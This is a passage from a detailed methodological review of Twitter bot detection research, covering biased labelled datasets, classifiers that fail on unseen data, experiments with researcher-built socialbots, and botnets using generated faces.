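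They computed 99 attributes for each account and sorted them into three groups. The first, which they call credibility, has 17 attributes that are mostly visible on the profile, such as age, follower and following counts, and bio length. It does not include the picture. The second group describes how much an account writes its own material or repeats others', and the third describes how its language and timing change. A program then placed the accounts on a two-dimensional map, with similar accounts close together.

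When the program used only the profile attributes, the three kinds of account overlapped nearly everywhere. Mazza and colleagues also used a program to group similar accounts into clusters, and scored the result by purity, the share of accounts that belong to the most common kind in their cluster. Random clusters would score about 0.36, because the three kinds are nearly equal in number. Clusters based on all the attributes scored about 0.9, and the profile attributes alone gave the worst results of the three attribute groups. Retweeting patterns and shared links were more useful for telling trolls from humans.

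The overlap suggests that there is no general profile of a troll or a bot. There could still be differences within a single discussion, since each group mixes different kinds of accounts, which can hide them. About 57% of the bots came from one dataset about stock-market tweets, and 28% of the humans were celebrities or verified users. If fake followers have few followers and another kind of bot has many, the two can cancel out, as the age differences did when Gilani and colleagues pooled accounts of different popularity.

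Elmas and colleagues found 797 of their 862 surviving retweet bots in the stock-market dataset, and the classifier used to label the dataset had marked 133 of them as human. Mazza and colleagues took 7,474 of their human accounts from the same dataset, so some of those may well be bought bots.

### Why removed accounts are a biased sample

Labels from a takedown don't depend on the researcher's judgment of a profile, but they may depend on Twitter's, and Twitter never published how it identified state-linked accounts. If its staff looked for accounts that joined on the same day, the removed accounts will tend to share joining dates, and a researcher who reports this has partly rediscovered Twitter's method.

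The retweet bots show how large the distortion can be. Most of the suspended accounts had joined within four days of each other, while the surviving accounts had joined over a span of years and showed no sign of bulk creation. Depending on which group a researcher had, they would conclude either that retweet bots are created in bulk or that they are old personal accounts.

Mazza and colleagues' comparison has this bias in both directions. Twitter released the trolls' data because it had removed them, while the bots' data had to be fetched again from Twitter, which no longer supplied anything about suspended or deleted accounts. The comparison is therefore between trolls that Twitter caught and bots that it had not caught or had decided to leave alone, which could explain any difference in age or followers between the two groups.

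The lists were also incomplete. While Zannettou and colleagues were finishing their paper, Twitter announced that it had found more than 1,000 further trolls and over 50,000 automated accounts. The accounts it found later may have been better disguised.

### Political botnets exposed by other evidence

Some political botnets, groups of bots under common control, were discovered through their behaviour. In *Dissecting a Social Botnet*, Abokhodair, Yoo and McDonald (2016) were studying tweets about the Syrian civil war when they noticed groups of accounts that kept retweeting each other. Seventeen of the 20 most active had stopped at the same moment, at about 06:30 UTC on 20 November 2012, when Twitter suspended them. By tracing the retweets backwards, the researchers identified 130 accounts, about 15 of which may have belonged to real people who had only retweeted the bots.

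The typical core account tweeted more than 1,600 times a week. Of the accounts, 43 lasted less than six weeks, all near the beginning, while 23 lasted more than 25 weeks. A sample taken in the botnet's last month would have contained mostly long-running accounts and missed the many that Twitter or the operators had already dropped.

Hegelich and Janetzko (2016), in *Are Social Bots on Twitter Political Actors?*, analysed the text of posts by a botnet from the conflict between Ukraine and Russia. They identified three kinds of behaviour, which they called mimicry, window dressing and reverberation, and note that bots which mimic humans can hardly be identified. According to Technical University of Munich's *Campaign 4.0*, Hegelich showed in 2015 that Ukrainian ultra-nationalists were using one program to control 15,000 profiles, which sent up to 60,000 tweets a day.

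The Ukrainian accounts averaged at most four tweets per profile per day, compared with more than 200 for a core account in the Syrian botnet. The rules for the 2016 US election required ten tweets a day, so they would have missed most of the Ukrainian accounts regardless of their followers.

Operators have also made the visible parts of fake profiles look convincing. *Social Network Analysis Reveals Full Scale of Kremlin's Twitter Bot Campaign* (Alexander, 2015) mapped nearly 20,500 pro-Kremlin accounts that had avatars and looked like those of real users. DFRLab's *The Many Faces of a Botnet* describes a network, apparently not a political one, whose accounts posed as Trump supporters, Russian models and Ukrainian florists. If a campaign had used this network, a researcher who read the bios might have concluded that the campaign had support from several countries.

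Some fake accounts are new. Miburo's *Are Pro-Russian Bot Swarms Making A Comeback?* reports on 28 accounts that kept posting identical text, which is how analysts found them. All of them had joined after 17 January 2022 and had computer-generated faces. This small, crude group fits the belief that bots are new accounts.

By late 2023 a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger was copying the profiles of ordinary users on X. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2024) reports that its network could produce up to 5,000 accounts within a few hours. Cloning an account is cheaper than stealing one, but a clone copies only what is on the profile, such as the picture and bio. Its joining date is the day it was created, and it does not inherit the original's followers. Account age and followers should therefore make a clone easier to detect than a stolen account, unless the operator also buys followers.

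### Fake accounts that people run, and the humans beside them

The fake followers of 2013 were proved to be fake but not to be automated. One of the bloggers' rules treated tweeting from anywhere but Twitter's website as a sign of a bot. Nearly all the humans had done so, mostly from phones and other apps, but only about 22% of the fakes had, so the rule was wrong 88% of the time. Some person or program must have set up the fake accounts and made them follow customers, but their tweets show little sign of automation.

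The Russian trolls were supposedly the human-run accounts, but about 38% of their tweets came from services that publish posts automatically, such as twitterfeed and IFTTT. Half came from Twitter's website. Many of these accounts were probably cyborgs, run partly by people and partly by software, so a study that labels them "trolls" and compares them with "bots" is separating two categories that overlap.

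A purchase is somewhat better evidence of automation. It shows that the seller could make the account act on request, and the retweets Golbeck bought came 3.4 seconds apart on average, which would be hard to do by hand. But some sellers' accounts belong to people who retweet strangers in exchange for retweets of their own. Elmas and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it, since most of the accounts' own tweets had received no retweets. They acknowledge that other markets may differ.

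The human samples in these studies are less reliable than the fake ones, because researchers can't buy accounts known to be human. Cresci and colleagues tested their profile-only random forest on 1,000 random Twitter accounts and 1,500 followers of Barack Obama. It flagged about 2.5% of the random accounts and about 11% of Obama's followers as fake. They had counted everyone in both samples as human, reasoning that fakes were rare on Twitter, so the 11% could be false positives, purchased followers or some of each. Both are plausible, because a president's followers likely include new users who don't tweet as well as fakes.

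Elmas and colleagues took their 27,622 humans from eight earlier studies, which had labelled them by different methods and for different purposes. Zannettou and colleagues chose random users whose activity matched the trolls', and this choice affected how popular the trolls seemed. Trolls with 7,000 followers seem unpopular next to these random users, who averaged 25,000, but would seem to have a very large following next to the median user in the general Twitter sample, who had 266.

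## Tests of whether profile rules carry over to other datasets

The studies described so far each compared bots and humans within one collection of accounts, and many of the differences they found may be specific to that collection. A stricter test is to learn a rule on one labelled dataset, apply it to another and compare how often it is right on each. This test is easy to run because many teams publish their labelled accounts as benchmark datasets, which other researchers reuse to train and test classifiers.

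Classifiers are usually tested on accounts held out from the dataset they were trained on, which is easier than labelling accounts from another dataset. A team might train the program on four-fifths of its accounts and report how well it labels the rest. Those accounts are new to the program, but the same people collected and labelled them in the same way. If the human accounts share some peculiarity because of where the team found them, the program can learn it and still score well.

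Accuracy, the share of correct labels, also depends on the proportion of bots in the dataset. Several of the tests below therefore use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of bots correctly labelled and the share of humans correctly labelled. Labelling every account a bot gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whatever the proportion of bots.

### Rules that need one or two questions

Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), who wrote *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, originally wanted to study harmful information and needed to remove the bots first, according to Walsh in *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*. A standard program sorted the first dataset they downloaded with 99% accuracy, and they assumed they had made a mistake.

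Hays and colleagues trained shallow decision trees on 11 benchmark datasets. Each tree classifies an account using at most four yes-or-no questions. They could compare the tree with the best published detector on ten of the datasets. The tree's accuracy was within ten percentage points of the detector's on nine of those datasets and within five on seven.

| Dataset | Question | Accuracy | How the team collected or labelled the accounts |
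|---|---|---|---|
| Spambots, bought followers and humans (2017) | Has it ever tweeted "earthquake"? | 0.98 | The humans came from a project on natural disasters |
| The same | Has it liked more than 16 tweets? | 0.98 | Possibly the same reason |
| Honeypot accounts (2011) | Did it join after 27 November 2009? Does it follow more than 508 accounts? | 0.91 | Collection of spam accounts began in December 2009 |
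| TwiBot-20 (2020) | Is it verified? | 0.82 | The crawl started from well-known users, and verified accounts automatically counted as human |

In the disaster project, an automated account replied to people who had tweeted about an earthquake to ask for more information, and those who answered became the humans in the dataset. The question about likes uses a number shown on the profile and looks more like a real difference, but its threshold of 16 may also suit only the groups sampled. People who answer a stranger's question are probably active users, and spammers and bought followers have little reason to like anything.

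The honeypot dataset supplied Botometer's first training examples. Hays and colleagues suggest that few of its bots had joined more than a month before collection began because active spam accounts did not last long. The date in the rule reflects how young those bots were, but it is useless for accounts collected in 2016. The rule's other threshold, which flags accounts that follow more than 508 others, also fails on the 2016 US election study. Under that study's rules, every bot followed at least 750 accounts and every human at least 475, so the threshold would flag all of the bots and nearly all of the humans.

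### One profile rule in three datasets

The verification rule, which labels verified accounts as human and all others as bots, is the easiest to compare across datasets. Its balanced accuracy on TwiBot-20 was 0.80. The published scores are consistent with a test set in which no bots and about 60% of humans were verified, in which case the rule caught every bot and wrongly flagged about 40% of humans.

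A rule that labels unverified accounts as bots would label every account in the 2016 US election dataset a bot, because Stieglitz and colleagues excluded verified accounts from both the bot and human groups. It would be right about all 771 bots and wrong about all 693 humans, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

The rule that unverified accounts are bots would do even worse on the accounts that Ippa and Hashimoto compared in the 2023 Japanese local elections. There, 10.6% of the supposed bots were verified, against 2.5% of the humans, so the rule would label 89.4% of the bots and 2.5% of the humans correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 0.46. Ippa and Hashimoto regarded the verified "bots" as false positives. Relabeling them as humans would raise the balanced accuracy to only slightly above 0.5, because most people are not verified.

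### Scores on unseen datasets

Hays and colleagues also trained random forests on all the benchmark datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. The forests used four counts that nearly every dataset contains: an account's followers, the accounts it follows, its tweets, and the user-made lists that include it. Their balanced accuracy was 0.71 to 0.83 on held-back accounts from the datasets used for training. The table compares their results on the unseen datasets with the results of shallow trees trained on each of those datasets. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and group sizes.

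| Dataset left out | Tree trained on it (balanced accuracy) | Forest trained on the others (balanced accuracy) | Bots the forest caught | Humans it wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwiBot-20 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 33% | 23% |
| Accounts reported as misclassified by Botometer | 0.69 | 0.56 | 39% | 27% |
| Italian retweeters, 2018 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 21% | 15% |
| US midterms, 2018 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 77% | 23% |
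| Stock-market tweets | 0.80 | 0.56 | 40% | 28% |
| Spambots, bought followers and humans (2017) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 82% | 14% |
| Gilani and colleagues' sample, 2016 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 14% | 9% |
| Bought followers and humans (2015) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 98% | 32% |
| Senders of malicious links (2013) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 99% | 75% |
| Honeypot accounts (2011) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 51% | 38% |

The two middle columns are not a perfect comparison because some trees could use tweets as well as the profile. Even so, seven of the ten forests scored between 0.52 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. On TwiBot-20, the forest classified 52% of the accounts correctly, while calling every account a bot would have been correct for 56%. The forest missed six in seven of the automated accounts that Gilani and colleagues' students had identified, but it flagged three quarters of the humans in the malicious-link data as bots.

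Two of the three better results are weaker than they look. All the bots in the 2015 dataset are bought followers that also appear in the 2017 dataset, so the forest was trained on every one of them. It caught 98% of these bots but wrongly flagged 32% of the humans, who were not in its training data.

Some random forests trained on one dataset did clearly worse than guessing on another. Hays and colleagues explain that this can happen when bots are much more active than humans in one dataset and much less active in the other. The forest then learns a difference that is real in the first dataset but reversed in the second.

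Profile rules may fail on other datasets because each dataset contains a different type of bot, in which case a rule for spammers would work on other spammers. Hays and colleagues tested this by training decision trees to identify which dataset a bot came from. For spammers from seven datasets, the trees' balanced accuracy was 0.75, compared with about 0.14 for guessing.

Bought followers were even easier to trace to their batch. With a single question, a tree could distinguish followers bought for the 2015 study from those bought for a later study with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. Separating bought followers from humans equally well took up to four questions. A rule learned on one batch may therefore fit a seller's stock at the time of purchase better than it fits bought followers in general.

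### Leaving out one botnet

Five years earlier, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test on botnets in *LOBO*. They gathered more than 20 groups of bots, over 1.5 million accounts, and trained a classifier on 30 attributes, including follower and following counts, their ratio, the length of the bio and many attributes of the tweets. To keep the largest groups from dominating, they took 500 accounts from each group that was big enough. They then removed one group at a time from the training data and measured how many of that group's bots the classifier still caught.

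When the training data included every group of bots, the classifier was correct about 94% of the time. It caught an average of only 57.5% of the bots in a group left out of the training data, and the rate varied widely between groups. It caught 98% of a group called the Bursty Bots but fewer than 1% of a group that advertised paid phone apps.

The Bursty Bots had no followers and followed nobody. Echeverría and colleagues found their human accounts by starting from one real user and moving outwards through the accounts that people followed, so almost every human in the sample had at least one follower. A program could learn from the other groups that an account with almost no followers was a bot, which would make the Bursty Bots easy to catch.

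Adding a few examples of a new group to the training data often helped a great deal. With eight of the app advertisers included, the classifier caught 72% of the rest, and with 32 it caught 95%, which suggests the accounts were very alike. For bots caught with honeypots, 256 examples raised the share only from 80% to 84%. A researcher studying a new election could therefore gain a lot by labelling a few dozen accounts by hand if the bots come from one operator. If they come from many, the labelled accounts may not help the classifier much in finding the others.

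### Rome in 2014 and the US midterms in 2018

Two of the election datasets give very different results in these tests. The first comes from the 2014 Rome mayoral election, in which a group of automated accounts promoted one candidate. Cresci and colleagues included these bots in their 2017 dataset, alongside human accounts that tweeted in English. The bots tweeted mostly in Italian, so a program with access to the language could separate the two groups immediately, but this would not help in an Italian election, where the humans would also tweet in Italian.

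Echeverría and colleagues did not use language as a feature. A classifier trained only on the Rome bots recognised 97% of others from the same group, while one trained on the other groups caught only 49% of the Rome bots. (The paper's description swaps this group with the app advertisers, but the group sizes show which is which.) The 49% result also varied more than most when the researchers drew new samples, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. So a classifier trained on existing data might have caught anywhere from a third of the campaign's bots to well over half, depending on which accounts were in the training set.

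The data from the 2018 US midterms gave much better scores. One question separated the bots from the humans with a balanced accuracy of 0.95, although the paper does not say which. The forest trained without the midterm data reached 0.77. Hays and colleagues attribute its relative success to overlapping data or to a research group that collected several of the datasets in similar ways. But a team at Indiana University built the midterm dataset, and the datasets it resembles came from Italy.

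The way the accounts were labeled is a better explanation. *Scalable and Generalizable Social Bot Detection through Data Selection* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Indiana team identified the bots by suspicious correlations in when accounts were created and when they tweeted. The team picked the humans by hand from people who took an active part in the discussion. Accounts created together are similar in age and have had equally little time to gather followers, so this method produces a fairly uniform group of bots. Accounts that were hard to judge presumably ended up in neither group. Twitter later suspended most of the bots, which the team took as confirmation, although Twitter may have looked for the same signs.

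The share of bots in a dataset also affects how many of the flagged accounts are actually bots. Bots make up 84% of the midterm dataset. In a discussion where 15% of accounts were bots, the forest that caught 77% of bots and flagged 23% of humans would flag about 116 bots and 196 people in every 1,000 accounts. Most of the flagged accounts would belong to people, even though 0.77 is one of the best results for an unseen dataset.

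### Followers per day of account age

Yang and colleagues tried to build a classifier that would work on unseen data using only account profiles. Each tweet that researchers collect includes the account's profile, so the classifier needs no further requests to Twitter. It can also classify an account as it was on the day of the tweet, even if Twitter has since suspended it, which BotOrNot could not do for Bulat's Turkish accounts.

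Yang and colleagues left out account age because it depends on when researchers collected the data and because including it made their program less accurate in tests. Instead they divided each count by the account's age in hours to get a rate, which allows a fairer comparison between old and new accounts. Expressed per day, an account with 600 followers has gained an average of two followers a day if it is 300 days old, but 0.2 a day if it is 3,000 days old.

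The number of followers gained per hour is an average over the account's whole life, so it cannot distinguish slow, steady growth from a batch of followers bought last week. An account that lies dormant for years before a campaign will have a low rate even if it grows quickly once the campaign starts. The classifier also still has indirect access to the account's age, because it has the follower count, and dividing that by the followers gained per hour gives the age.

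When Yang and colleagues trained a program on one dataset and tested it on another, no dataset produced a program that worked well on all the others. Some AUC scores were below 0.5, which means the program tended to rank humans as more bot-like than bots. Bots that were easy to detect were not especially useful for training.

They therefore tried 247 combinations of eight training datasets to find the one that did best overall, which used five of the eight. The table compares the AUC on four other datasets of the program trained on those five, the same program trained on all eight, and Botometer.

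| Test dataset | Botometer | Five chosen datasets | All eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declared bots and verified humans | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| US midterms, 2018 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Gilani and colleagues' sample, 2016 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Italian retweeters, 2018 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

More training data made the program worse on all four datasets. On the midterm data, training on the five datasets raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.99. But Yang and colleagues chose the winning combination partly by its results on these four datasets, so the test data were not truly unseen. Some of the 247 candidate combinations would do well on the midterm data by luck. The two datasets that people had labelled account by account remained difficult for every version.

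The best cut-off for the bot score did not carry over either. It was 0.48 on the training datasets, where the program caught 93% of the bots, and 0.32 on the other datasets, where the program caught 68%. Finding the right cut-off requires labelled accounts from the new discussion, which researchers who rely on an existing classifier usually lack.

### Which attributes the programs rely on

Yang and colleagues also examined how each attribute affected the score of their best program. Many followers, many likes and a high ratio of followers to accounts followed pointed to a human. Following many accounts, adding them quickly and having a long username pointed to a bot. They take this as support for the idea that bots readily follow other accounts but attract few followers.

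The pattern may come largely from the training data. More than half of the humans in the five chosen datasets (5,918 of 10,557) were celebrities, and about 88% of the bots were the spambots and bought followers of the 2017 dataset. Comparing celebrities with bought followers would make a large following look like a sign of a human even if ordinary people and ordinary bots had the same number of followers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation depends on the training data.

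In *Exploring social bots*, Lopez-Joya, Diaz-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gathered profile and tweet attributes from earlier papers, added 19 of their own and tested them on the 2015 and 2017 datasets and on TwiBot-20. They kept the growth rates, the follower-to-following ratio, tweets per day, account age and several measures of the username. They discarded nine measures of how hard the bio is to read, and whether the name or bio contains the word "bot". A random forest using the attributes they kept did better than earlier methods on several performance metrics.

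They kept account age, which Yang and colleagues had dropped. Both choices suit their purposes, because age can be very useful within a dataset whose bots joined at about the same time but misleading outside it. Doing well on three datasets separately does not show that a rule learned on one would work on the others. The 2015 and 2017 datasets also share their bought followers, so an attribute that ranks high in both has not passed two fully independent tests. The word "bot" probably helped little because few of the bots in these datasets identify themselves as bots.

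### The reply to Hays and colleagues

Cresci and colleagues, whose group built the 2015 and 2017 datasets, replied to Hays and colleagues in March 2023. They objected that the earthquake question relied on information leakage, because it depended on how researchers had found the human accounts, and nobody has that information when looking for unknown bots. They are right that the question is useless for detection. But Hays and colleagues had given the tree every word in the tweets, and say they learned where the word came from by reading the accounts afterwards. If a tree can find such a leak, so can a neural network trained on the same tweets, and the network's near-perfect score is then weak evidence that it recognises bots.

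They also called it unfair to compare trees tailored to one dataset with detectors that probably generalise better. This is a reasonable caveat. The forests that Hays and colleagues moved between datasets used only four counts, so their failure is directly relevant to profile rules but weak evidence about programs that also use tweets. However, Echeverría and colleagues' classifier, which did use tweets, also missed more than 40% of the bots in an average unseen group.

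Cresci and colleagues argue that bot datasets have peculiarities because one operator creates and runs the accounts in a botnet for one purpose. The accounts will therefore resemble each other however carefully researchers collect them. A representative sample of all bots would require knowing about botnets that nobody has discovered. This argument is convincing for bots, and it implies that the better dataset documentation Hays and colleagues recommend would not solve the problem by itself.

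The word "earthquake", though, was a peculiarity of the human accounts, which had no common operator to explain it. Hays and colleagues also found that shallow trees could assign human accounts to the right one of six datasets with a balanced accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing. The differences between the human accounts in each dataset must come largely from where each team looked for people and how it chose them.

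Two other objections are that Hays and colleagues' newest dataset dates from 2020 and that they did not test methods that search for groups of accounts behaving alike, which can work without labels. Christopher Bouzy, who founded the detection service Bot Sentinel, made a similar complaint in Fast Company Middle East's *New research*. Group-based methods may well carry over better, but most of them use the timing and content of posts, so their success would not show that rules about followers or bios carry over.

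Cresci and colleagues also pointed out that Hays and colleagues had attributed the earthquake accounts to the wrong study, and a later version of the paper includes the correction. They agree with Hays and colleagues' main point that classifiers trained on labelled accounts depend heavily on their training data and struggle with unseen bots, but complain that earlier papers, including Echeverría and colleagues' and Yang and colleagues', had already shown this. They still defend bot research as useful, because detectors have helped platforms find and remove harmful campaigns.

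### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer programs still have this problem. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) reports a test on one benchmark dataset, which an algorithm split into ten communities of closely connected accounts. Detectors trained on the labels of one community carried over poorly to the others. Programs that first learned general patterns from the network without using the labels did better, and the paper's own program did best. Differences between labelling teams cannot explain the drop, since all the accounts came from one dataset, so a rule can apparently fail between communities on the same platform.

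A larger dataset is not necessarily a more independent test of a profile rule. The labels of TwiBot-22 depend partly on profile data, so a profile rule could score well by agreeing with them, even though *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) reports that they were 10.5% more accurate than those of TwiBot-20.

Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained a program on 13 older datasets and tested it on two collected later, which is closer to the situation of someone studying a new election. During training, the program learned to separate bots from humans while suppressing information that would reveal which dataset an account came from. Hays and colleagues had used such information to trace bots to their source. Qiao and colleagues report that their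 program generalised better than the older programs they compared it with, including some based on large language models.

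## Experiments with bots built to pass as people

All the comparisons so far depended on someone deciding which accounts were bots. Researchers who build their own bots avoid this problem because they know software runs the accounts. They also know which profile settings they chose, so they can separate the effects of automation from those of their own choices.

### 120 bots with varied settings

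For *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2015), Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues ran 120 socialbots for 30 days, probably in 2014. Every bot had a name, a bio and a picture that volunteers chose to look like a typical student photograph. Each began with ten tweets, and with a few followers because bots aimed at the same users followed one another.

The researchers varied four settings:

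- **Gender.** Half the bots had female names and pictures, and half had male ones.
- **Activity.** Half became active about every 30 minutes and half about every hour. Each time, a bot posted or retweeted something and followed between one and five people.
- **Posting method.** Half only reposted other people's tweets as their own. The rest also posted sentences that a simple statistical program had assembled from their target users' tweets.
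- **Target users.** Forty bots targeted random users, 40 targeted users who tweeted about software development, and 40 targeted software developers who followed each other.

Gender was the only one of these visible on the profile.

The bots gained 4,601 follows from 1,952 different users, or about 38 follows per bot. More than a fifth of the bots passed 100 followers within the month. Freitas and colleagues call this relatively high popularity because 46% of Twitter users had fewer than 100 followers. The other 54% had at least 100, so the typical bot was less popular than the typical user, though most users had been on Twitter for much longer than a month.

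The target lists contained 600 people, so at least 1,352 of the 1,952 followers came from outside them. Some of those followers may have been other people's bots, because the researchers excluded only follows from their own bots.

Freitas and colleagues used a factorial design, which tests every combination of settings, to find out which settings mattered. Gender, activity and posting method had two values each, which made eight combinations, and each target group had five bots per combination. They left out suspended bots, averaged the number of followers for each combination and calculated how much of the variation among the eight averages each setting explained.

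| Target users | Gender | Activity | Posting method | Combined effects of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random users | 4.2% | 61.9% | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Users tweeting about software | 4.0% | 72.6% | 2.8% | 20.6% |
| Connected software developers | 20.5% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 28.2% |

The shares of variation explained are based on squared effects, so they exaggerate the differences between settings. Among random users, activity explained about 15 times as much variation as gender, but its effect on the number of followers was about four times as large.

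Each row adds up to 100%, so this method attributes all the variation in follower numbers to the bots' settings. Some of that variation is chance, because even five bots with identical settings would end up with different numbers of followers. Activity stands out clearly enough in all three groups to be a real effect. The 20.5% for gender is less certain. By a rough calculation, if only activity mattered, chance alone would give gender that large a share of the remaining variation about one time in eight, and the researchers had three groups in which this could happen.

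The most active bots also followed the most people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of posting from that of following. It also can't show how much worse a bot would have done without a picture or bio, since every bot had both.

Freitas and colleagues don't report how many accounts the bots followed. If a bot followed all 200 people on its list and the 39 other bots in its group, and had the average number of outside followers, its following-to-follower ratio would have been about 3. The bot-detection rules for the 2016 US election would have counted that ratio as a sign of a bot, even though the account's picture and bio looked human.

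Twitter suspended 38 of the 120 bots during the month. Most were among the last the researchers created, probably because Twitter had become suspicious of so many new accounts from the same source. Bots that posted synthetic sentences were also more likely to be suspended.

### Fifteen bots with different first contacts

In a later experiment, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021, *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*) ran 15 bots, called drifters, on Twitter from 10 July to 1 December 2019. The bots differed only in whom they followed first. Their shared program posted, retweeted, liked, replied and followed accounts at random times, and it could not distinguish liberal from conservative content.

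The researchers gave the drifters the names of fictional robots, pictures of robots and random quotations as bios to avoid impersonating anyone. They also adjusted the drifters' behaviour to lower their scores on Botometer, a bot detector, so an account could score as fairly human even though its profile openly suggested a robot.

Chen and colleagues divided the drifters into five groups of three. Each group started by following one news source, then five accounts the source followed and five of its followers. The table shows how many different accounts each group was connected to, counting only those for which the researchers report bot scores. The ratios are based on these counts, so they are approximate.

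| First account followed | Accounts followed | Followers | Following-to-follower ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Nation* (left) | 282 | 172 | 1.6 |
| *The Washington Post* (centre-left) | 261 | 118 | 2.2 |
| *USA Today* (centre) | 206 | 65 | 3.2 |
| *The Wall Street Journal* (centre-right) | 323 | 205 | 1.6 |
| *Breitbart News* (right) | 414 | 299 | 1.4 |

The drifters that started with *Breitbart News* had more than four times as many followers as those that started with *USA Today*. A rule that treats a ratio of at least 1.5 as a sign of a bot would have flagged only four of the five groups, although the same program ran them all.

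Chen and colleagues report that drifters on the right gained followers significantly faster than those on the left, and that both gained them faster than those in the centre. Their test used nearly 400 observations per group, but each group had only three bots. A chance encounter with a well-connected user could affect a drifter's growth for weeks, so the p-values are probably too low, as they were in the study of the 2016 US election.

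Only one news source represented each political position, so the results may partly reflect traits specific to *Breitbart News* or *USA Today*. Chen and colleagues found that drifters gained more followers when their first contact was popular among accounts with similar politics, but the first contact's overall influence made no difference. Partisans who readily follow one another may also follow a newcomer who seems to share their politics, even one with a robot as its profile picture.

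### What a bot's maker controls

Software ran the accounts in both experiments, but their profiles differed widely. A bot's makers have full control over its picture and bio, and one team used students' faces while the other used pictures of robots. Makers also control how many accounts a bot follows, within the platform's limits.

A bot's follower count depends on what other people do, but its makers can influence it by choosing whom the bot follows, and they can buy followers, as Cresci and colleagues did. Makers can't edit the joining date, but they can open accounts long before they need them or obtain old accounts that were stolen or resold. For example, accounts opened just after a US presidential election can age for almost four years before the next one.

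A difference between the profiles of bots and people therefore mostly reflects how much effort or money the makers spent. If so, bots should look most like people in the attributes that cost least to imitate. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, provides some evidence of this from 2,432 older Twitter accounts:

| | Bots | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Has a bio | 89% | 86% |
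| Mean account age on 1 January 2018 | 1,429 days | 2,420 days |
| Mean following-to-follower ratio | 14.6 | 1.5 |
| Verified | 1% | 46% |

The bots were slightly more likely than the humans to have a bio, which is easy to write, but their accounts were almost three years younger on average. Reviewers had labelled the accounts by looking at their profiles, so some of these differences may reflect the reviewers' criteria. Nearly half of the human accounts were verified, which makes them an unusual sample.

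Katyal argues that detectors should rely on an account's history, because operators can now have a language model rewrite everything their bots post. A classifier that used account age, follower and following counts and other profile data had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used the text of the bio and a single tweet. When Katyal edited the bots' tweets to look more human, the profile-data classifier did about as well as before, as expected, because it didn't use the tweets.

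A harder test would also change the bots' account histories, for example by giving the bots the ages and follower counts of bought accounts. Katyal acknowledges that detection by age will miss patiently built accounts, but argues that buying old ones costs money and leaves traces.

### Bots that end up in the human group

If some people put more effort than others into making their bots look human, detectors will mostly catch the bots made with little effort, and researchers will count the rest as human.

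Imagine a discussion with 1,000 people and 200 bots. Half the bots have careless makers and half have careful ones.

| | Accounts | Without a profile picture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Careless bots | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Careful bots | 100 | 5 (5%) |

Suppose a detector catches every careless bot and no careful one. The researchers would report that 80% of bots had no picture, compared with 5% of the 1,100 accounts they took to be human. But counting the bots the detector missed, 85 of the 200 bots, or 42.5%, had no picture. The real gap is therefore 37.5 percentage points, half the reported 75. The share among supposed humans is the same as it would be without any bots, so the researchers would have no reason to suspect that one in eleven of these accounts was automated.

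The error matters most when judging accounts with pictures. According to the study's labels, only 20 of these 1,065 accounts (about 2%) are bots. The real number is 115 (about 11%).

False positives can further widen the gap between supposed bots and supposed humans in how many lack a profile picture. If the detector also flagged the 50 people without pictures, 87% of the supposed bots would have no picture, compared with fewer than 1% of the supposed humans. Both missed bots and the false positives that Gallwitz and Kreil criticise could therefore distort a study.

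Real bots differ in how often platforms catch them. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020) reports that platforms removed about 60% of older types of bots but only 5% of newer ones. If a discussion had 1,000 of each, a list of removed accounts would contain 600 older bots and 50 newer ones, making 92% of the list older bots. Newer bots would make up 70% of those still active.

Selection can also make bots seem to change less than they do. Ng and Carley found consistent differences between bots and humans in data from 2018 to 2021 and concluded that bot technology does not evolve drastically. They may be right, but they labelled all the accounts with the same classifier, which would keep finding accounts like its training examples each year even if most operators had moved on to better bots.

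Ferrara and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody knew how many bots there were and that researchers might have found only a small fraction of them. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers have a complete list of the bots they built. Twitter suspended only 38 of the 120 bots in the 2015 experiment, so anyone relying on suspensions to identify them would have counted the other 82 as human. But experiments show only how bots built by researchers look. Freitas and colleagues avoided spam and malicious content, and most political operators have different aims and budgets.

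### Generated faces

Image generators have made it easy to give each bot its own face. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, examined 1,420 Twitter accounts, collected between November 2022 and January 2024, that used such faces. The pictures came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator that places the eyes at the same position in every picture.

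The 1,420 accounts had profile pictures with human-looking faces, but the rest of their profiles often did not look human. Of these accounts, 1,066 belonged to a network that retweeted the same few accounts, including Elon Musk's and Fox News's. On average, accounts in the network had 10 followers and followed 56 accounts, while the other 354 had 68 followers and followed 163. Most of the 1,420 had joined in the previous two years. BotometerLite, which uses only profile data, labelled 75% of them as likely bots.

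These accounts are also a selected sample. One group of 67 was found because its accounts had posted phrases such as "as an AI language model", which careful operators would have deleted. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes a larger network of 1,140 accounts that apparently used ChatGPT and combined fake personas with stolen pictures. Detectors for generated text could not distinguish these accounts from people, but the accounts' coordination revealed them.

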